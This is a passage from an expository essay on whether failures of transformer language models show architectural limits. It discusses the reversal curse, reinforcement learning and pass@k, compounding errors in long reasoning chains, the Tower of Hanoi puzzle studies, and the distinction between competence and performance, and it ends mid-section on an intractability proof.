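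Larger models were no better at reversing facts learned in training, and the problem also affected facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can answer the reversed question when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the architecture can reverse a fact in its prompt. But training on a fact in one direction does not store it in a way that the model can retrieve from the other.

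The training objective explains much of this. A model trained on "A is B" learns to predict B after A, but not A after B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are too rare to appear in both directions. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, this greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Because the remedy changes only the data, its success is strong evidence against an architectural limit.

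Other training objectives help too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, with GLM, which is trained to fill in missing passages. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The models differ in several ways, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another remedy for the curse in models that generate one token at a time. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn by restoring hidden tokens. It also notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence is not always a valid test. For example, "Anna is a doctor" does not imply that the answer to "Who is a doctor?" is Anna.

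Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such objectives on four benchmarks. Models could answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the name that came first in the original statement. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. The remedies thus show that there are weights that let a model answer in both directions, but not that the models have learned the general rule that a fact can be read either way.

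### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

There is a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. To compare a model before and after such training, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

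pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has only two problems, and training makes the model better at one but worse at the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | Over 99% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does much better than it did before training, but with 256 it does much worse. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), across several model families and tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) did better with many. The base models could already generate the trained models' reasoning, which suggested that reinforcement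 learning had not added abilities. Training on a stronger model's outputs, however, could add them.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide new abilities. It tracks the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial fraction of them became solvable during training, including some on a benchmark outside the training data. But the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

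This is good evidence that the total understates what training adds, but a base model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Lucky guesses can also inflate a base model's score. On the AIME exam, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

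"New ability" is also hard to define. A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so with unrestricted sampling, a base model will eventually produce any correct solution that fits in its context window. If an ability is new only when the base model could never produce the solution, then raising the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two counts as improved reliability, even though a user would see it as a new ability.

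*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes three effects of training: preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning helps when the model's most common answer is correct, but can destroy a correct solution that the model finds only occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Ran-Milo and colleagues that a mix of easy and hard problems worked much better than hard ones alone.

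Studies of the models' internals also give mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It also found features that the base model already had and that training only amplified. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training improved arithmetic by changing which outputs the model prefers, not how it represents errors internally. These results are compatible because they concern different features and tasks. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, but sometimes lets a model solve problems that it previously could not solve in practice.

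For the same reason, a failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of an architectural limit than a failure of training on correct solutions. If none of the model's attempts earns a reward, training provides no information about how to reach suitable weights, even if suitable weights exist.

### What would point to the architecture

Failed fine-tuning would be good evidence of a limit on depth if it formed a particular pattern:

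- The failure begins at about the same length with different formats, datasets, random seeds and objectives, including objectives that teach the model the intermediate results.
- More data, more training and greater width hardly increase that length, but extra layers do.
- The same training procedures succeed on a similar task for which researchers have constructed suitable weights.

Multiplication does not fit this pattern. Changes in format and objective raised models' accuracy from about 1% to 99% or more without adding a layer, while the 12-layer model that Bai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did no better than the two-layer one. The reversal curse does not fit either, because training on reversed text alleviates it and using a larger model does not. Failing without a chain and succeeding with one is also not enough to establish the pattern. In experiments by Satariyan and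 colleagues, a chain raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication to 100%, but a two-layer model can do almost as well without one.

Permutation tracking fits better, because in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments extra layers helped far more than extra width, which suggests that depth was the main constraint. But these results do not show how far a given number of layers can go. The eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained went much further than Merrill and Sabharwal's results would predict, and a better training procedure might find weights that go further still.

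## Errors in long chains of reasoning

The proof that a transformer can follow five cups through a list of any length assumes that every token in its chain is correct. Trained models make mistakes, and a longer chain gives them more chances to make one. The best-known argument for this limit on reliability applies to any system that generates text token by token, not only to transformers.

### The compounding-error argument

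The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that large language models "are doomed" because they are autoregressive. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the text can never return. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n,

which falls towards zero exponentially as n grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller. But in a post that the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he adds that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely".

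The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how fast errors compound. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, the probability that it gets all of them right is 0.99^1023, or about 3 in 100,000.

The formula follows from its premises, so the argument depends on whether real models satisfy them. Miranda lists three premises: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. The formula also assumes that every token is critical.

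In ordinary text, many continuations are acceptable. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a text can depart from anything in the training data and still make sense. So n should count only the critical steps, where a mistake would make the final result wrong. If the error rate is 0.1% per step, a chain with 10,000 critical steps is almost never right, but one with 50 is right about 95% of the time.

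The formula changes even more if a model can recover from its errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether generation could correct itself. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If a chain leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, in the long run it is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, however long the chain gets. Miranda proposes testing this alternative on systems with an automatic checker but reports no results. Recovery also helps only while the answer can still change, so a model can fix a wrong row in its chain of thought but not a wrong move in its final list of moves.

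According to Sawtell-Rickson, LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption. If a model misreads the rules in 1% of problems, gets every step of those problems wrong and makes no other mistakes, its average error rate per step is 1%, but it solves 99% of problems at any length.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

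Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned in writing.

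Only the effect of length reduces the chance of an error-free run, because such a run contains no mistakes that could cause more. LeCun's formula can therefore be too optimistic for models that answer without a chain. Earlier mistakes make it harder for a model to recover.

Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to make the opposite point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about

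ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a short test can therefore let a model complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. So even if all the premises hold, the argument does not establish a fixed length at which models must fail.

Repeating each step can lower the error rate without changing the model. Suppose a program asks for each move three times and takes the majority, and each try is independently right 99% of the time. The majority is wrong with probability of at most

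3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

All 1,023 moves are then right about 74% of the time, instead of 3 times in 100,000.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size and reported failures that they did not attribute to compounding errors.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
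|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one free space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

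The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, versions of the same models without a chain of thought did as well or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and at high difficulty both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains, even though they usually had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

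Compounding errors alone would make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi appear to collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that got each move right 99.5% of the time would solve five disks 86% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time. But a constant error rate cannot explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in the training data.

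### The replies and the revision

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that a complete list of moves can exceed a model's output limit. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials.

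The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about output limits explains less of the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen therefore suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that the models usually made their first wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that merely stopped writing would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. They also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% with sampling,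 so random sampling alone does not explain its mistakes.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still did badly from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

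Later models can carry out much longer procedures. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps of the running-total task in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. These results are not directly comparable with those from the Apple puzzles, which are harder to plan, but they show that transformers are not generally limited to chains of a few hundred dependent steps.

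### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The system is built from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model that does not write a long chain of thought before it answers.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. A program called the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often incorrect.

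If a correct answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each try at a step is correct with probability p = 99.9%, and an answer wins the vote once it leads by k = 3. The vote then goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a run of about a million steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. With one try per step, the chance of success would be about 1 in 10^456. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

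Voting on single steps also keeps the cost down. If each call had to return m moves, two answers would seldom match, and the cost would grow in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost about 23,000 times as much as asking for one.

The voting formula assumes errors in repeated tries at the same step are independent, which was only roughly true. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong twice. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than independence predicts, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been wrong more often than right on even one step, more votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

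As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same. Each call had a short prompt, so no long history could interfere with it. LeCun's formula with a constant error rate e describes this system well, though voting makes e tiny.

### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that long chains fail because of the architecture. Their main test gives a model a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that turns it into a target row. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of 19 to 31. The paper calls this depth the deterministic horizon. The accuracies in the table are for puzzles deeper than 20 swaps.

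| Model | Chain of thought only | With an exact solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |

For all twelve models, the ranges were 17% to 42% without the solver and 76% to 94% with it.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken. The chance of getting d steps right is then at most about

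exp(−0.02·d − 0.0005·d²),

which reaches 50% at 22 steps. They suggest that attention spreads over more and more tokens as the chain grows, so the model reads its own earlier results less precisely.

To test whether the limit is architectural, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. They had predicted that accuracy would rise by less than 3 percentage points if the limit was architectural, and it rose by 0.9. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one point, and telling the model the right number of swaps added 4 to 7.

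A ceiling that held for every setting of the weights would contradict proven results about chains. Transformers with suitable weights can track a sequence of permutations of any length by writing down each new order. With 16 items there are about 21 trillion orders, too many for one token each, but the model can write the row item by item. The puzzle also requires finding the swaps. Once the items are numbered by their place in the target row, bubble sort finds the swaps by repeatedly exchanging neighbours that are in the wrong order. It gives a shortest solution and takes polynomial time, so idealized transformers can carry it out in a chain of polynomial length.

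The fine-tuning result is weak evidence against this. It comes from one small model and one dataset, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplication experiments showed how much a different format or training objective can matter. The training solutions were also as short as possible, which may be a poor way to teach a procedure that benefits from writing out intermediate rows.

A narrower version of the claim might still be true, which is that attention in real models loses accuracy over long chains in ways that training seldom overcomes. But Guo and colleagues calculate that a single layer of a GPT-3-sized model could distinguish states amounting to about 18,000 bits. The order of 16 items takes 44 bits, so they conclude that total capacity is not the constraint. The spread of attention that they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they did not measure the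 effect that would have to explain the rest. The horizon also differs between models of similar design, and they ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' horizons are lower bounds. The range of 19 to 31 steps thus describes twelve models on one kind of puzzle, under particular settings.

### The shape of the decline

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting small errors add up over the text. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold, because choosing a token rounds the result to the nearest valid option. This explanation doesn't require reasoning to collapse or the task to be one the model can't express. In this model, errors at different steps are correlated, so the usual formula for accuracy over n steps, (1 − e)^n, where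 e is the error rate per step, fits the paper's data poorly.

Their own formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve for r = 0.0001 with an exponential curve that has the same value at length 100.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Constant, independent errors |
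|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy first stays near 100% and then drops quickly, which can look like a sudden failure of reasoning even though the noise grows smoothly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. One task was a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks and an explicit algorithm in the prompt. The formula fitted almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt forced the model to use one method. This suggests that the model had been switching methods. Other assumptions about how noise accumulates fitted about as well, so the formula's good fit does not establish the mechanism.

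A practical test supports the idea that attention fails to keep track of position. When prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its position, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels work much like the markers that helped small transformers handle longer problems.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how the decline in accuracy on longer tasks depends on model size. They tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks with up to 500 items: adding numbers, checking nested brackets, computing parity and finding the item at a given position in a list. Accuracy fell approximately as exp(−n/ν) towards a floor, where n is the number of items and a larger ν means a slower decline.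 For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the 0.69th power of the number of parameters, so doubling the size of a model raised it by about 60%. Larger models did not reach their correct answers in fewer tokens.

LeCun's formula predicts an exponential decline, with e = 1/ν, or 3.8% per number for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. But the TC0 bound cannot explain the failures, because all four tasks are in TC0 and the models could also write a chain of reasoning. Accuracy also fell with length when the model only had to find one item in a list, so the number of dependent steps is not the only cause. Errors in locating items in a long text probably contribute.

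The curves in the two studies have different shapes, and the studies used different models. Laber and colleagues tested five Qwen and Llama models trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. They caution that their results may not extend to other model families, and that the different base models may have influenced the trend.

Size does not remove every kind of mistake either. *ARBOR* (2026) counted reasoning failures per 100 steps in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Every type of failure occurred at all three sizes. Several became rarer from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but only one of these became rarer still at 32 billion. Leading models also differ a lot in how often they make mistakes. In the question-and-answer game of *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of eight games at a set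 size of 16, while five other leading models gave none in 40 games.

### More computation than in training

If a model could use extra tokens to check and repair its work, its accuracy would not have to follow any of these curves. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that benefit from longer reasoning only up to the amount used in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens would have this ability if using a million tokens led to better answers. Tillman sets the training amount so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks at or below it, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the comparison.

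According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked this ability. AI companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps not in all domains. It may be easier to achieve in mathematics or cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. Outsiders usually can't verify such claims, because companies don't publish how much computation each training task used.

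If Tillman is right, many of the measured declines come from models that could not make use of more computation. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested DeepSeek-R1, among other models, and the models that Laber and colleagues tested were trained on its outputs. The shorter chains that Shojaee and colleagues saw on the hardest puzzles would then reflect how those models were trained. A newer model might keep working and find its mistakes. That would undermine the premise that errors are permanent, though it would not make the model perfectly reliable.

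### What tools and agent teams change

Tools move part of the computation out of the transformer. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, an exact solver found the whole series of swaps, and the model only had to describe the puzzle to it and pass on the result. The remaining 6% to 24% of failures came from formatting and copying. The combined system is much more reliable, but this gain does little to explain why the model failed on its own. The solver helped at every depth they measured, so tools do not become useful only at the horizon.

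When Lawsen asked for a program, the model had to know the method, but a computer would carry out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. Excluding tools makes sense for studying how reliable a model's chains of reasoning are, but not for finding out whether it can get the puzzle solved.

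In the million-move run, an ordinary program stored the position of the disks, started each call and counted the votes. Each call needed only the current position, so the context window no longer limited the length of the task. The TC0 bound still applied to every forward pass, but the program added as many sequential steps as the puzzle required. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the success to this division into small steps together with cross-checking, which a single agent lacks.

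Adding agents is not enough. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in a dialogue. The pair began to struggle at four disks, earlier than the single model, and often made legal moves back and forth without progressing. The successful system had a known strategy, a short prompt for every move and a vote on each result.

Those conditions are hard to meet in open-ended work. Meyerson and colleagues started with a task already divided into steps and assumed that the correct answer to each step is the model's most likely one. When nobody knows the right steps in advance, the model has to find them, and voting cannot correct a planning mistake that most attempts share.

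## When a failure is evidence of an architectural limit

The million-move run succeeded because a program asked the model for one move at a time. If the researchers had instead asked gpt-4.1-mini for the whole list at once, it would probably have failed, and some readers would have taken the failure as evidence of a limit of transformers. Others make the opposite mistake of treating proofs of Turing completeness as if they settled what real models can do. Both arguments rely on premises that people seldom state.

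### From one model's failure to all transformers

The argument from a failure at some task T to a limit of transformers goes as follows:

1. A particular model failed a test of T.
2. If its weights allowed it to do T, it would have passed the test.
3. If any weights for its architecture could do T, training would have found them.
4. If its architecture cannot do T, no other transformer can either, whatever its size and however much it writes.
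5. So transformers cannot do T.

The argument fails because its premise about training is wrong. In the multiplication experiments, a two-layer transformer failed after ordinary training but succeeded with an additional training objective.

The other premises may also be false. A model can fail a test that its weights would allow it to pass, and a real limit may not apply to all transformers. The five-cup limit, for example, applies only to a single pass.

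A theorem can replace the premises about testing and training, but only for the resources it covers, such as a given number of layers and a given number of tokens before the answer.

### From a universality theorem to no limits

The opposite argument begins with a theorem:

1. For every computer program, there are weights with which an idealized transformer can carry out the program by writing a long enough chain.
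2. There is a program for every task that matters.
3. If suitable weights exist for an idealized transformer, developers can train a real one to do the same and can afford to run it for long enough.
4. So transformers have no fundamental limits.

The theorem is proved. The second premise is false if it covers problems like the halting problem, but many people would accept it for practical tasks. The argument fails at the third premise. In the parity problem with 32 unknown bits, for example, suitable weights exist, but training on final answers alone did not find them.

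Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, raise the same objection to a related argument based on the universal approximation theorems. According to these theorems, a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. They reply that the theorems do not show whether training on finite data will find the right weights. Landgrebe and Smith are among the strongest current sceptics of human-level AI, but they accept that what a network can represent is not the bottleneck, so their case does not depend on an architectural limit.

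An older sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, makes a similar point about scale. It argues that enthusiasts need more than a result about what is possible in principle; they also need some idea of when a model will get close to that.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures in infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular situation. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but at a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor motor control.

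Some failures persist when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this safer evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

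In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without referring to knowledge. They distinguish three reasons a competent language model may fail.

A model may fail a test because the test demands an additional skill. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model does not also have to make an explicit judgment about grammar. Mismatched conditions can similarly distort comparisons with people. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and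 training. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

A model can also fail because it has too little computation at the time of the test, and Millière and Rathkopf put the limits of a single forward pass in this category. They also describe a looped transformer that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". With few loops, the model ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks", but running more loops with the same weights reversed the ranking.

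The third reason is interference inside the network. A model that has learned a general method for modular addition can still give wrong answers because it has also memorized particular sums.

The weakness of this approach is that people can disagree about what counts as "ideal conditions". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly without tools. The failure is evidence against analogical reasoning if counting is part of the task, but not if it is a separate skill. More data alone cannot settle that disagreement. For the five cups, people can avoid it by stating in the claim what resources the model has, for example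 "in one forward pass" or "with one written token per swap".

### How much a failure counts

Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked.

This is right as a warning against hasty conclusions, but too strong if taken literally. A correct answer may be memorized or a lucky guess, and many failures under varied conditions can be good evidence that an ability is absent, as they were for Nim.

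A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with that ability would rarely fail the same test. Suppose a model with the ability would fail 40% of the time, while a model without it would always fail. One failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 1/0.4 = 2.5. Failures in five independent formats, each with these same failure rates, multiply the odds by 2.5⁵, or about 98. But if all five formats share a flaw, such as forbidding written steps, the five failures together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

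### Old failures and new models

People also keep citing failures after newer models have overcome them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses papers that make current systems look less capable than they are. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding distracting sentences to a passage fooled reading-comprehension systems. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of their test. By 2019 the language model XLNet scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

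Bowman also randomly sampled ten analysis papers on pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a transformer from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of common sense, but that score didn't reflect a limit of its architecture, since DeBERTa, a newer model with nearly the same architecture, was right 96% of the time.

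Test sets that contain only questions a model got wrong can also be misleading. Researchers can build such a set for any model that ever makes a mistake, and the model will score 0% on it even if its mistakes are rare. Similar models will also do badly. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how often any of the models would fail on ordinary questions.

Bowman considers hype a real and harmful problem, but he also worries that exaggerated claims about limits damage researchers' credibility and leave society unprepared for systems that work.

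### When "more scale may fix it" is testable

These cautions can go too far. People can dismiss any failure by claiming that a better prompt, more training or a larger model might fix it, unless they also say what result would prove them wrong.

One way to test a claimed limit is to make a specific prediction in advance. Leo Gao's prediction that models would continue to struggle with combining facts without a chain of thought was specific enough that it could be proved wrong. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, which is much harder to score because people can disagree about what counts as a new way of being smart. At the end of 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would accomplish ten tasks. Because they fixed the tasks beforehand, neither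 side can choose its examples after seeing the results. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

A trend across model sizes can also lead to a prediction. Laber and colleagues found an exponent of 0.69 for addition, which implies that a model needs about 10^(1/0.69), or 28, times as many parameters to handle lists ten times as long. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so a similar model with about two trillion should handle such lists equally well. If it did no better on them than the 70-billion model, it would be wrong to blame the smaller model's failures on its size.

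The most informative tests change only the resource whose absence is thought to cause the failure. If a model loses track of the cups because it has too few sequential steps, writing down each order should help, and filler of the same length should help much less. If filler helps just as much, the explanation is wrong. Changing the training data removed the reversal curse, but increasing model size did not.

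### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

A general impossibility proof would make such tests unnecessary. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. Each example pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program A that is no longer than some limit K and satisfies

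Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those that a human might show in situation s, and n measures how long the description of a situation can be. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The program only has to beat this rate by a small margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over a fixed power of n. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

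The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of example bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it has no efficient solution under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have none.

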